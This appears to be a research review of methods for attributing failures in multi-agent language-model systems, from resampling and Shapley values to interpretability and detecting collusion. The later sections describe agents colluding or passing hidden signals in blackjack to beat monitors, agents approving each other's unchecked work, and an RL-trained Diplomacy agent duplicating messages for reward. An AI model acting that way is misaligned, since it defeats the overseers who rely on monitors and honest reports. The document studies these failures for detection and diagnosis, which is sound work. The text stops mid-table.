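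At the refund desk, the rule selects only the approver. This is useful for finding the last point at which the desk could have avoided the refund, but it is a strange account of responsibility, because the two agents are equally error-prone and both errors were necessary. Under the definition behind Who&When, the checker made the decisive error instead, because correcting either agent would have prevented the refund and the checker acted first.

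The step that the latest-step rule selects also depends on the number of continuations. Suppose the payment service, which acts last, fails at random in 2% of them. With 100 continuations, the investigator will usually find too few failures to distinguish the effect from zero, so the rule selects the approver. With several thousand, the effect is clear and the rule selects the payment service. An investigator can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to count.

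More seriously, resampling cannot detect a mistake an agent makes every time. On the toy desk, redrawing an action gives the same action, so both effects are 0, even though correcting either rule would stop the refund. A language model that approves the same bad request in 95% of runs has an effect of at most 0.05. Resampling measures how far the outcome depended on chance at a step, so it works best on occasional mistakes. To find a consistent fault, the investigator has to force a correct action or change the context.

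### Sharing responsibility between steps

On the toy desk, correcting either the checker or the approver has an effect of 1. The two effects add up to 2, although there was only one refund to prevent. The noisy desk has the same problem, with effects of 0.91 and 0.70 that add up to 1.61.

One way to avoid double counting is to track the probability of a wrongful refund as the run unfolds. It starts at 0.09, stays there after the archive summary, rises to 0.30 after the checker errs, and reaches 1 after the approver errs too. Each step's contribution is the change in probability, which is 0 for the summary, 0.21 for the checker and 0.70 for the approver. Macar and colleagues use the same kind of difference in their study of job applicants, comparing the chance of an interview before and after each sentence. The irrelevant summary now gets no credit, but the approver gets more than three times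 as much as the checker only because the approver acted second.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, remove this dependence on order by averaging over every order in which the steps could join the explanation. Let v(S) be the probability of a wrongful refund when the investigator keeps the steps in the set S as they were in the recorded run and redraws all the others. Let C be the checker's step and A the approver's. Then

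v(∅) = 0.09, v(C) = v(A) = 0.30 and v(C, A) = 1.

There are two possible orders. If the checker comes first, its mistake raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.30. If it comes second, its mistake raises the probability from 0.30 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these two increases:

φ_C = ½(0.30 − 0.09) + ½(1 − 0.30) = 0.455.

The approver's value is the same. Together they account for the full difference of 0.91 between this run and an average one.

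| Measure, after a run in which both agents erred | Archive summary | Checker | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the step, toy desk | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling the step, noisy desk | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Rise in probability as the run unfolds, noisy desk | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Shapley value, noisy desk | 0 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

The equal split depends on the agents being independent. In the earlier example of a desk with the same overall rate, the checker errs in 15% of runs and the approver, relying on its verdict, errs in 60% of those. Here v(C) is 0.60. The investigator finds v(A) by holding the approver's mistake fixed and redrawing the checker, which gives 0.15. The Shapley values become 0.68 for the checker and 0.23 for the approver. They still sum to 0.91, but the checker gets most of the responsibility because its mistake made the approver's much more likely. The latest-step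 rule selects the approver in both cases.

To calculate v(A), the investigator also has to create an artificial situation by keeping the approver's old decision while the checker makes a new one. If the new verdict is a refusal, the transcript may show the approver paying "because the checker passed the request". A real run would rarely include that sequence. Any later agent would be reacting to contradictory text, and Macar and colleagues' results with handwritten sentences suggest that its reaction could be unrepresentative.

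The other difficulty is the number of continuations required. A run of 20 steps has more than a million possible sets S, and each needs its own batch of continuations. Shah instead estimates the values from a random sample of orders, but a single order of 20 steps still passes through about 20 sets. At 50 continuations per set, each order takes about 1,000 continuations, and the estimate needs many orders. An investigator can reduce the number by first using a judge to narrow the run down to a few suspicious steps, but she then risks leaving out the real cause.

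Shah checked the method on two synthetic causal models. In the first, the outcome depended on the second of three steps, and the latest-step rule found that step. In the second, which had the same structure as the refund desk, the outcome was bad only if two steps both failed. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. The estimates added up to 0.909, compared with an exact answer of 0.91.

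These tests show that the estimators calculate correctly when the structure is simple and the probabilities are given. Shah also demonstrates the tool on a support agent, but the agent's tools are simulated and there is no independently known answer to check the result against. He does not report a measured rate of agreement between live and replayed runs. The claim that the method finds the right step in a real system of language-model agents is therefore untested.

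### Editing a run and resuming it

Developers usually want to repair a system as well as explain it, so other methods change a suspicious step and test whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (2025) does this for groups of agents. A language model reads the log and proposes an explanation of the failure. The software goes back to a saved point, edits the suspected plan or message, and lets the agents continue. If the run still fails, the explanation loses support.

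This needs a system that can save and restore its state. *DoVer* reports that adding this ability to the two frameworks it used took considerable engineering work, and that systems whose agents act at irregular times would need more. Its tests covered web research and mathematics problems. In part of the analysis, a language model judged whether an edit had been carried out and whether the agents had made progress, so its errors can affect the results.

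*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests the steps directly, without the initial explanation. It works with single agents that log each step in a structured form. For each step, a language model uses feedback about the failure to propose three small corrections. The step's responsibility score is 1 if at least one correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method keeps the smallest successful correction.

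The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks. Only 201 of those repairs come from MBPP, a set of programming problems where Bonagiri and colleagues could run the corrected code. For the other 354, on arithmetic, web search and medical questions, a language model predicted the result of the correction. These predictions have the same weakness as the transcript judge, though they may often be right. The MBPP counts are also inconsistent, since the 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, but the stated total is 947.

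A repair is limited evidence of what caused a failure. On MBPP, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, compared with 41.2% for *CausalFlow*, but the rewrites were larger and did not locate the mistake. Similarly, blocking the final payment would prevent all wrongful refunds but would not reveal why the desk approved them.

Noise makes the responsibility score much less reliable. At the noisy refund desk, the investigator could "correct" the archive summary three times and let the run continue after each attempt. The chance that at least one attempt avoids a wrongful refund is 1 − 0.09³ = 0.9993, so the irrelevant summary would almost always get a score of 1.

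The remedy is to continue many runs from the same point without any edit, and compare how often the outcome occurs with and without the edit. The desk pays wrongfully in 9% of continuations when the summary is unedited and in 9% when it has a harmless edit, so the edit no longer looks like a cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's REFLECT method adds two more controls, a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step, which help separate the effect of a correction's content from the effect of any interruption. Among published methods, including *DoVer*, *CausalFlow* and Causal Agent Replay, they found none that reports the replay certificate needed to show that its restored runs behave like the originals.

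Pakhomov and Nijkamp also sort the edits a researcher can make to an agent's history into four kinds, each suited to a different explanation:

- Repair the errors in the history. If the agent then succeeds, the visible errors were part of the problem.
- Keep the text identical but attribute it to someone else. In one experiment they cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared as their own thought.
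- Replace the history with neutral or idealised text of the same length. In repeated social dilemmas, replacing 78 of 80 past rounds with records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%.
- Insert an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none, and see whether the failure appears.

All four change what the agent reads, but they may leave damage outside the transcript in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of coding agents that had to fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each came with a correct copy of the rest of the code, but only 36.5% when they worked on the code as earlier fixes had left it. At the refund desk, an investigator might change the checker's message from "pass" to "refuse" while the database still lists the request as passed. The approver would then see two conflicting records, a conflict that didn't exist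 on Tuesday. To measure the full effect of the checker's mistake, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the checker acts, or change the message and the database together.

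## How to examine the inside of language models that act over many steps

Resampling can show that the checker's step made a wrongful refund more likely, but not what happened inside the checker's language model. To learn that, a researcher has to read or change the model's activations, which is harder when the prompt changes at every step.

### Three assumptions behind circuit discovery

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that circuit discovery relies on three assumptions that agents can break.

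They call the first one localizability, meaning that a few components and a few positions in the text, all within one step, account for the behaviour. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a researcher can change "keys" to "key" and trace which attention heads turn "are" into "is". An agent's prompt may contain a web page, a task and a history of earlier actions, with no obvious word to change. The agent's decision may also depend on many components that each contribute a little, so disabling any one of them hardly changes it.

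Toy systems are stationary by construction, meaning their inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's context grows after every action and its environment changes. Activation patching compares one pass through the model with a baseline, but these changes leave different steps of an agent's run, such as steps 3 and 7, without a common baseline. The mistake that caused a failure may also have come several steps before the failure appears, so the step where it appears may be the wrong one to examine.

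The third assumption is that the system is closed, meaning that everything that determines the outcome is inside the model. A web agent could perform the same computation on two different days and get different results because someone updated the website in between.

How much the last two matter depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know why the approver chose to pay, given its prompt, can save that prompt and study a single pass through the network, as in any static task. But if the refund was wrongful because the purchase record was out of date, the same activations would have accompanied a correct refund on another day, so no circuit can explain why one was wrongful and the other correct. The later version of the paper, by Aghzal and colleagues, lists only localizability and stationarity. Localizability is the more basic problem because it can fail even for one saved prompt.

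### A web agent that names missing buttons

Aghzal and colleagues tested these ideas on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, as it navigated live websites. At each step, the prompt contained the task, a summary of the page, up to three earlier steps, a list of available actions, and an instruction in capital letters to choose only from that list. Over 300 episodes, the model took 2,071 actions, 32.6% of which named page elements that were not on the list.

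In one episode, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the car dealer CarMax's website. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not among the available actions. It could have clicked "Shop" instead. Decoding the model's intermediate predictions at each layer showed that, in the last quarter of the network, the errors usually settled on a plausible label such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The model seemed to arrive at a general strategy and name a button to match, whether or not the page had one.

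The researchers then looked for the components responsible. They started from cases where the model had produced a valid action and disturbed one component at a time, either multiplying an MLP layer's output by ten or adding random noise to an attention head. Most of these changes did little, and the invalid actions that some produced were unlike the model's natural errors, which are well-formed names. For example, amplifying the MLP in layer 15 turned one valid name into a string beginning "VA R-1000000000". Breaking a component can cause a failure without explaining the failures that occur naturally, as with the transistors on the simulated chip.

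Next, they tried to repair the errors by changing components in about 40 combinations. The best combination tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the MLP output in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the errors and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Because valid actions are about twice as common as errors, it broke more than half as many actions as it fixed. The result may also be partly due to chance, since it is the best of about 40 attempts.

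Steering worked much better. This technique adds a fixed direction to a model's activations to push its output one way. The researchers took the direction from a probe that they had trained to separate errors from valid actions:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖.

Here w is the set of weights the probe learned, σ is the standard deviation of each activation in the training data, and dividing by ‖w/σ‖ gives v a length of 1. The minus sign makes v point towards valid actions. Adding α × v in layer 17, when the model starts to identify a page element, fixed 85.4% of errors and broke 7.0% of valid actions at a strength of α = 40. At α = 80, it fixed no errors and broke 96.9% of valid actions.

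They then presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, and kept the tasks and page elements the same. The same direction fixed only 58.1% of errors in this format. The last column of the table shows what each pair of rates would mean for 1,000 actions, of which 326 start as errors.

| Intervention | Errors fixed | Valid actions broken | Errors left per 1,000 actions |
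|---|---|---|---|
| Best change to attention heads and MLP layers | 8.9% | 2.4% | 313 |
| Steering, original format | 85.4% | 7.0% | 95 |
| Steering, numbered list | 58.1% | 7.0% | 184 |

The steering tests seem to have been small. Every reported fix rate is a multiple of 1/41 in the original format and of 1/31 in the new one, which suggests that the researchers tested 41 errors in the first and 31 in the second. If so, a 95% interval for the drop in fix rate runs from about 7 to 48 percentage points. Steering probably gets worse when the format changes, but the size of the drop is still uncertain.

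Steering supports an action claim much better than a mechanism claim. It shows that the direction affects what the model does, but not which components or parts of the prompt produce it.

### Which part of the prompt mattered

Aghzal and colleagues used a version of activation patching on cases in which the model wrote "Search". They added random noise to one part of the prompt, then restored the original activations piece by piece.

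Noise in the action list cut the average probability of "Search" to 0.33. With noise in the task description or at the start of the element's identifier instead, the probability stayed at 0.67 or 0.68, so the action list clearly contributed to the prediction. Restoring activations recovered up to 0.36 of the lost probability, with the peak in the model's last layer. That layer feeds directly into the prediction, so the recovery gives little evidence about where the model reached its decision.

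Patching also did not identify which property of the list led to "Search". In the earlier example with France and Italy, changing one word changes the answer, but the researchers found no such word here.

Even the importance of the list varied between steps. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same page element, so its name also appeared in the history. Adding noise to the action list in these steps did not change the agent's choice. An investigator who damaged only the list would wrongly conclude that it had no influence, just as changing one neighbour at a time misled the investigator of the cellular automaton. Damaging the list and the history together would avoid this mistake, but she would only think to do so if she already suspected that the history mattered.

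Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build matched pairs of valid and invalid actions by removing the chosen action from the list and running the model again. The model made an error in only 38% of these cases. In the rest it chose another valid action, so there was no invalid action to complete the pair. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same element only 28% of the time, and the similarity of the words on their pages was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two unaltered runs on a live website might also diverge, so a comparison with plain reruns would be needed to tell how much of the difference came from the edit.

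### How far one model and one error can take the argument

A single example can show that methods that work on toy tasks can fail on an agent, but not how often they fail. Aghzal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one kind of task and that other methods might do better, but they expect the same difficulties elsewhere. To support this, the later version of their paper cites research on coding agents whose early misdiagnoses spread into later repairs, and on tool-using agents that never recover from choosing the wrong tool. That research makes it plausible that causes are often spread over several steps, but it does not test whether patching or probing would find them.

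The web-agent study also does not establish whether the methods failed because the agent acted over many steps. Every decision the researchers analysed came from one fixed prompt, and a static task with an equally long list of options might have caused the same problems. Running the same tests on such a task would separate the two explanations. Acting over many steps does explain the problem with the matched pairs, which stopped matching as the runs continued.

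Aghzal and colleagues treat the invented page elements as an example of a trajectory-level failure, which develops over several steps, as opposed to a surface-level failure, which is visible in the output. But a short program can catch every one of these errors by comparing the action with the list. This gave the researchers exact labels for training their probes, which also made the study easier than most. Nobody has an equally reliable check for an approver whose reasoning gradually leads it to approve a bad refund, so such failures are likely to be harder to explain.

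### Why probes and features fail on unfamiliar data

Steering became less accurate after the format changed, and the probe's predictions also got substantially worse. This may be because a probe learns whichever combination of activations best separates its training examples. Part of that combination may track the error itself, and part may track how errors happen to look in JSON. The second part becomes useless or misleading when the format changes.

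A sparse autoencoder may not learn a separate feature for a concept that rarely occurs in its training text, such as persisting with a plan after a tool has failed. Aghzal and colleagues tried an existing autoencoder for Qwen with 131,072 features. Of the ten features that differed most between errors and valid actions, most promoted words unrelated to the errors. They examined only one autoencoder and one layer, so a better layer might also have helped.

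At least a change of format is easy to notice. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that a probe's readings can reverse within one conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, and used pairs of yes/no questions and answers. For example, they asked whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and recorded the model's activations as it processed "Yes" and again as it processed "No". They then trained a probe to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and measured how well it separated them:

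margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Here φ is the probe's score, qᵢ is a question, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are its correct and incorrect answers. A positive margin means correct answers score higher overall. A question whose correct answer scores 2 and incorrect answer scores −1 adds 3 to the margin. If those scores later become −1 and 1, it subtracts 2.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed a simple test. Its margin turned negative after a short exchange in which a user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. The probe might only have learned which answer the situation called for, so they added opposite-day examples to its training data. They also chose the layer where the probe worked best on general questions, including general questions asked within the conversations they planned to test.

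They then gave the model pre-written conversations as if it had taken part in them. In one, it discussed whether it was conscious. In another, it moved from the spiritual power of chakras to claiming to be a god. In both, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the topic of conversation. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell, from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions stayed at 95%.

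A researcher who tested the probe only on general questions would therefore have concluded that it still worked. At the refund desk, a probe for false claims might correctly classify statements about geography in the tenth message of a conversation and still misclassify the customer's story about the lamp. Researchers need to test such a probe at several points in a run, on the question it is supposed to answer. The same applies to probes for collusion between agents.

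Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations follow the role it is playing. When it read a scripted argument between two copies of itself about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. If they are right, the probe may have measured what the current character would assert, which matched the truth only at the start. That would be a different error in the original interpretation, but the probe would be just as unreliable for detecting lies.

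The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so testing only small models may lead researchers to underestimate it. The same steering intervention also sometimes changed the model's behaviour in opposite directions at different points in a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, several chosen because they were dramatic. They also read the activations after the answer had appeared, so they did not establish that these representations cause the model's answers. None of the conversations involved an agent using tools to complete a task, and an ordinary refund request may cause much less drift than a conversation about being a god.

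### Diplomacy and the usefulness of readable features

A sparse autoencoder can also help researchers sort through transcripts, even when they have no access to the activations of the model that acted. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. They trained a large Qwen3 model to play by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn rewards more likely. Two training runs, only one of which improved the model, produced 6,400 game records.

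They then passed the transcripts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features of Gemma's autoencoder became active. These features describe the text as Gemma represents it, and so cannot show how the Qwen model chose its moves. Yan and colleagues turned them into hypotheses about training in four steps:

1. Record the most active features on the text the agent wrote, in 900 games from the successful run.
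2. Find the features whose activity rises or falls as training goes on.
3. Ask a language model to describe each of these features and rate how interesting it is from 1 to 5, and discard those below 3.
4. Ask a language model to group features that capture similar behaviour and write one hypothesis for each group.

One group of features, related to Napoleon, empire and royal titles, led to the hypothesis that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. For comparison, Yan and colleagues also had language models summarise the games in stages and propose hypotheses from the summaries.

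Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They rated a hypothesis as interpretable if they thought they could apply it unambiguously to new examples, and as helpful if they thought it was worth exploring further.

The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses improved predictions. A judge saw two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came later, with and without the hypothesis. Three language models served as judges first, then 32 people. The last two columns of the table show how many hypotheses gave the language models a statistically significant improvement, and how many raised people's accuracy by any amount.

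| Source of hypotheses | Rated interpretable | Rated helpful | Improved language models' predictions | Improved people's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 86% | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 72% | 63% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Grouped features | 83% | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The experts liked the hypotheses from summaries best, but these did worst in both prediction tests. Without a hypothesis, people guessed correctly about 48% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 100% with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly divided the map into "your area" and "my area", and to 83% with the one about the imperial persona. It fell to 20% with the hypothesis that the agent increasingly used foreign languages, partly because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign text. Yan and colleagues conclude that features that seem helpful may be "worse than useless to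 humans".

These figures are uncertain because the 277 responses include at most about 15 per hypothesis, and guessing on 15 responses would often score anywhere from 27% to 73%. The choice of excerpts also favoured the hypotheses. If a hypothesis said that a behaviour increased, the researchers chose a late excerpt that was likely to show it and an early one at random. A reader who knew the hypothesis could then pick the right excerpt even if, for example, royal titles were equally common throughout training. When Yan and colleagues chose both excerpts at random for the language models, the average gain was 7 to 8 percentage points, about the same as before but far below the gains for the best hypotheses.

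They also added ten of the grouped hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained agent. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. They report a p-value of 0.006, which matches 20 games per condition, but they describe only ten. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, ten games per condition would give a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. The experiment also doesn't show which of the ten hypotheses helped.

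A finding about repeated messages is easier to trust because a simple text search confirmed it, without relying on anyone's interpretation of a feature. The agent earned a small reward for each message it sent during some phases of the game, and the autoencoder's features indicated that it had begun sending duplicates. It had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The text search confirmed this pattern too.

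### Better tools for models or explanations of whole systems

Aghzal and colleagues propose extending the existing tools by training sparse autoencoders on agents' own runs, developing methods that follow a plan as it forms over several steps, and building benchmarks where the cause of each failure is known. They argue that testing an agent's behaviour is not enough, because such tests can show when an agent fails but not why, and may miss rare failures. If researchers knew how a model commits to a plan, they could watch for a bad one before the agent acts on it.

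In *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues propose explaining an agentic system as a whole, because failures can arise between its components. In their example, a hospital system's referrals to palliative care gradually drift from what they should be. Monitoring detects the change, and further analysis traces it to how the system weighs its memory and passes work between components. The example shows how such an investigation could proceed but does not test whether the method finds the right cause.

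The ATLIS framework has five layers, according to the Vector Institute's *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*: real-time monitoring of behaviour, analysis of circuits, connecting circuits to the agent's reasoning steps, analysis of several agents together, and safety. Monitoring takes little enough computation to run all the time. *As we move from models to systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reserves full circuit extraction, which takes a lot of computation, for responding to incidents.

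The two proposals therefore overlap. ATLIS relies on circuit analysis for one of its layers, and if that analysis cannot explain why a web agent wrote "Search", including it in a larger framework does not fix that. But even a perfect account of the approver's circuits would not reveal that the checker had read an outdated purchase record. The level to examine should depend on where the failure arose, which the experiments from the previous section can help establish.

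At the refund desk, an investigator could first resample each agent's step and force the correct action at each one. If correcting the approver's decision changes the outcome, she could save the approver's exact prompt and examine the model's activations on that fixed context. But if both agents responded correctly to the information they received, she should check the database and the messages between them before examining activations.

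## How to explain what several agents do together

An investigator may correctly explain each agent at the refund desk and still be unable to explain what the two do together. Suppose she knows why the checker and the approver each err in 30% of runs. A wrongful refund happens only when both err in the same run, and she can't work out how often that happens from the two separate explanations.

### Agents that fail together

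If the errors are independent, both agents err in 9% of runs, as in the earlier examples. But suppose both run on the same language model, which tends to misread handwritten receipts, and 45% of requests include such a receipt. Each agent errs on two thirds of those requests and on no others, so each still errs in 0.45 × 2/3 = 30% of runs. Both err in 0.45 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 20% of runs.

| Outcome of a run | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
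|---|---|---|
| Both err, so the desk pays a wrongful refund | 9% | 20% |
| Only the checker errs | 21% | 10% |
| Only the approver errs | 21% | 10% |
| Neither errs | 49% | 60% |

If two agents each err on 30% of requests, the share of requests on which both err can be anywhere from 0%, if their errors never overlap, to 30%, if they always do. Finding the actual share requires recording both agents' errors in the same runs.

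A shared weakness could produce the numbers in the last column, but so could the approver's trust in the checker's verdict. Either would explain why the approver errs in two thirds of the runs in which the checker errs. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by making the checker err on every request. The desk will then pay wrongful refunds in 67% of runs if the approver is following the checker, but in only 30% if the cause is the shared misreading.

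The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the approver relies too much on the checker's verdict, the company could hide that verdict. If both agents misread the same receipts, hiding the verdict would change nothing, but running the approver on a different model might help. If the new model also erred 30% of the time, but independently of the checker, wrongful refunds would fall from 20% to 9% without either agent becoming more accurate. Shapley values would not help identify this repair, because they would split responsibility for each refund equally between the two agents and leave out the model they share.

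### False alarms in a large group

Monitoring each agent separately causes a different problem. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an honest agent 1% of the time. With 50 honest agents and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

To bring the chance of any false alarm down to 1% for the whole group, the false-alarm rate for each agent has to fall to about 0.02%. The stricter threshold this requires misses more dishonest agents. If honest agents' scores follow a bell curve, and a dishonest agent scores three standard deviations higher on average, the original threshold catches that agent 75% of the time and the stricter one about 30%.

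Correlation between agents also affects how false alarms are distributed. If all 50 agents share a model, an odd request might raise all their scores at once. In the extreme case, 99% of runs would have no false alarms and the other 1% would have 50. The average is half a false alarm per run with or without correlation, but an investigator who sees 50 agents flagged together could easily mistake the effect of an odd request for a conspiracy.

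### Combining the agents' scores

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) try to detect collusion by combining readings from the activations of every agent in a group. They count a group of two or more agents as colluding if its members have communicated, directly or through others, and then all take a harmful action. The system's operator decides what counts as harmful.

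Their first definition also required that an agent would not have acted without the communication. They dropped this condition because testing it means rerunning the system with messages removed, which is often impossible. The weaker definition makes collusion harder to tell from correlated error. Two agents that exchange messages and then make the same harmful mistake could meet this definition even if the messages had no effect.

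The method starts with a probe. Rose and colleagues trained it to separate colluding agents from honest ones, using activations from the middle layers of the model at the end of each agent's public messages. The probe's weights give a direction d, and agent j's score is

sⱼ = zⱼ · d,

where zⱼ is that agent's standardised activations. A higher score means that the activations look more like a colluder's. The researchers then combine the readings from four agents in one of five ways:

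- Peak Suspicion is the highest of the four scores.
- Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- The Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the variance, range and average of the scores, together with the Deception Split.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of score, joins their full activations into one long list, compresses it, and trains a classifier on the result.

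Three invented runs show how the first two can disagree.

| Scores of the four agents | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Peak Suspicion does not distinguish between the three runs. Deception Split ranks the run with two high-scoring agents first and does not flag the last run, in which all four agents have raised scores. This avoids a false alarm if an odd request raised the scores, but it would also miss a conspiracy among all four agents.

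### Why no test is known to be best

If agents could collude in only one way, there would be a best test for collusion. The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies to a choice between two fully specified hypotheses. For a given rate of false alarms, the test that catches the most real cases is the one that compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis.

Collusion is not a single hypothesis, because the monitor does not know who is involved. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and 50 agents can form about 10¹⁵. One standard approach, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, uses whichever group fits the data best:

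Λ = max_G p_G(x) / p₀(x).

Here x is the observed data, p_G(x) is the probability of that data if group G is colluding, and p₀(x) is its probability if nobody is. Rose and colleagues prove that this test reduces to Peak Suspicion if collusion raises one unknown agent's score, and to Deception Split if it raises the scores of exactly two agents out of four by the same amount. Both proofs assume that the scores follow bell curves and are independent of each other. They acknowledge that the scores will generally not be independent, and agents that share a model and read the same conversation are an obvious example.

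Nobody has shown that a single test is best for every possible group and strength of signal, and Rose and colleagues think it likely that none exists. Their argument is easiest to see with scores over time. If a monitor scores an agent in 100 rounds, and honest scores have a standard deviation of 1, neither the highest score nor the average is a good test for both brief and constant collusion. An agent that colludes once, scoring 5 points above normal, stands out by its highest score, but its average rises by only 0.05, which is half the standard error. An agent that colludes in every round, scoring only 0.5 above normal, hardly changes its highest score but raises its average by five standard errors.

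Repeated monitoring also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 50 independent checks of one agent have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false alarm, the same as one check of each of 50 agents. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy from sequential statistics. The monitor starts with an evidence total of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by how much more probable the new data are under collusion than under honesty. If no agents are colluding, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. If each round's data are twice as probable under collusion, the total passes 100 after seven rounds. The guarantee no longer strictly holds if the monitor picks the best-fitting group each time, and the researchers have not yet tested the procedure on real agents.

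### Results on NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark with three tiers. In each tier, they tell two of four agents to collude, so the collusion is a planted cause. They also run every scenario with four honest agents for comparison.

Core consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as medicine, finance and law. The two colluders confer in private and then try to win the vote for a chosen option. The researchers kept only the 36 runs in which both colluders voted for that option and showed some sign of coordinating. They trained the method on 16 fields at a time and tested it on the remaining one.

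The other two tiers, Transfer and Stego, test whether a probe trained only on Core works elsewhere. Transfer has six kinds of group work, including reviewing code, recommending shares and writing a news story. Stego has 20 sessions of blackjack in which two players secretly pass information to each other in public.

The researchers tested four open models. The table gives the AUROC for each tier, with the best of the five statistics in brackets.

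| Model | Core, range of the five | Transfer, average | Transfer, best | Stego, average | Stego, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 (Asymmetry Probe) | 1.00 | 1.00 (several) |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 (Deception Split) | 1.00 | 1.00 (several) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 (Asymmetry Probe) | 0.92 | 1.00 (Sorted Concatenation) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.64 | 0.72 (Activation Alignment) | 0.71 | 0.99 (Activation Alignment) |

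The probe clearly learned something that carries over from committees to other tasks. But the "best" columns overstate how well the method would work in practice, because someone monitoring a new system has to choose a statistic before knowing which will work. With GPT-OSS, Activation Alignment had an AUROC of 0.99 on Stego, while Deception Split had 0.40, which is worse than chance. With Qwen3, Activation Alignment was perfect on Stego but no better than chance on Transfer (0.48). Rose and colleagues think collusion makes agents' activations more alike in some tasks and less alike in others.

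A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates a monitor needs. On Transfer, with Llama, the best statistic caught only 38% of collusive runs at a threshold set for 1% false alarms. If a company used such a detector on 10,000 runs, 100 of them collusive, it would correctly flag 38 runs and wrongly flag 99, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. Even the 1% is uncertain, because Transfer has only 36 honest runs. If none of them raised an alarm, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8%.

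Larger groups made detection harder on Transfer. With two colluders among eight agents instead of four, the AUROC for Qwen3 fell from 0.84 to 0.51 with Peak Suspicion and from 0.88 to 0.58 with Deception Split. A fall would be expected, because more honest agents might score highly by chance. Performance on Stego stayed almost perfect.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. A colluder's instructions to conspire are still in its context when the researchers record its activations, so the probe may only detect that an agent has read such instructions, whether or not it follows them. As precautions, Rose and colleagues gave all four agents the same final request, varied the wording of the instructions, and made some honest agents argue aggressively. They also trained a second probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should.

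That last check shows that the method does not find differences where there are none. But no agent in either half had been told to collude, so the check cannot show whether the probe detects collusion or the instruction to collude. The discarded runs could help, because in some of them the agents were told to collude but ignored the instruction. If the probe gives those agents high scores too, it is probably detecting the instruction.

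### From instructed to emergent collusion

A harder test is to look for collusion that nobody asked for. Rose and colleagues used another research group's set-up, in which two agents judge each other's work over ten rounds. A software fault limits the length of their messages, so neither agent can send enough for the other to check the work properly. In 229 of the 480 rounds in the resulting dataset, Verdict, at least one agent accepted the other's work anyway.

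The researchers then applied the probe and statistics from Core without any further training. Both datasets came from Qwen3.

| Statistic | AUROC on Verdict |
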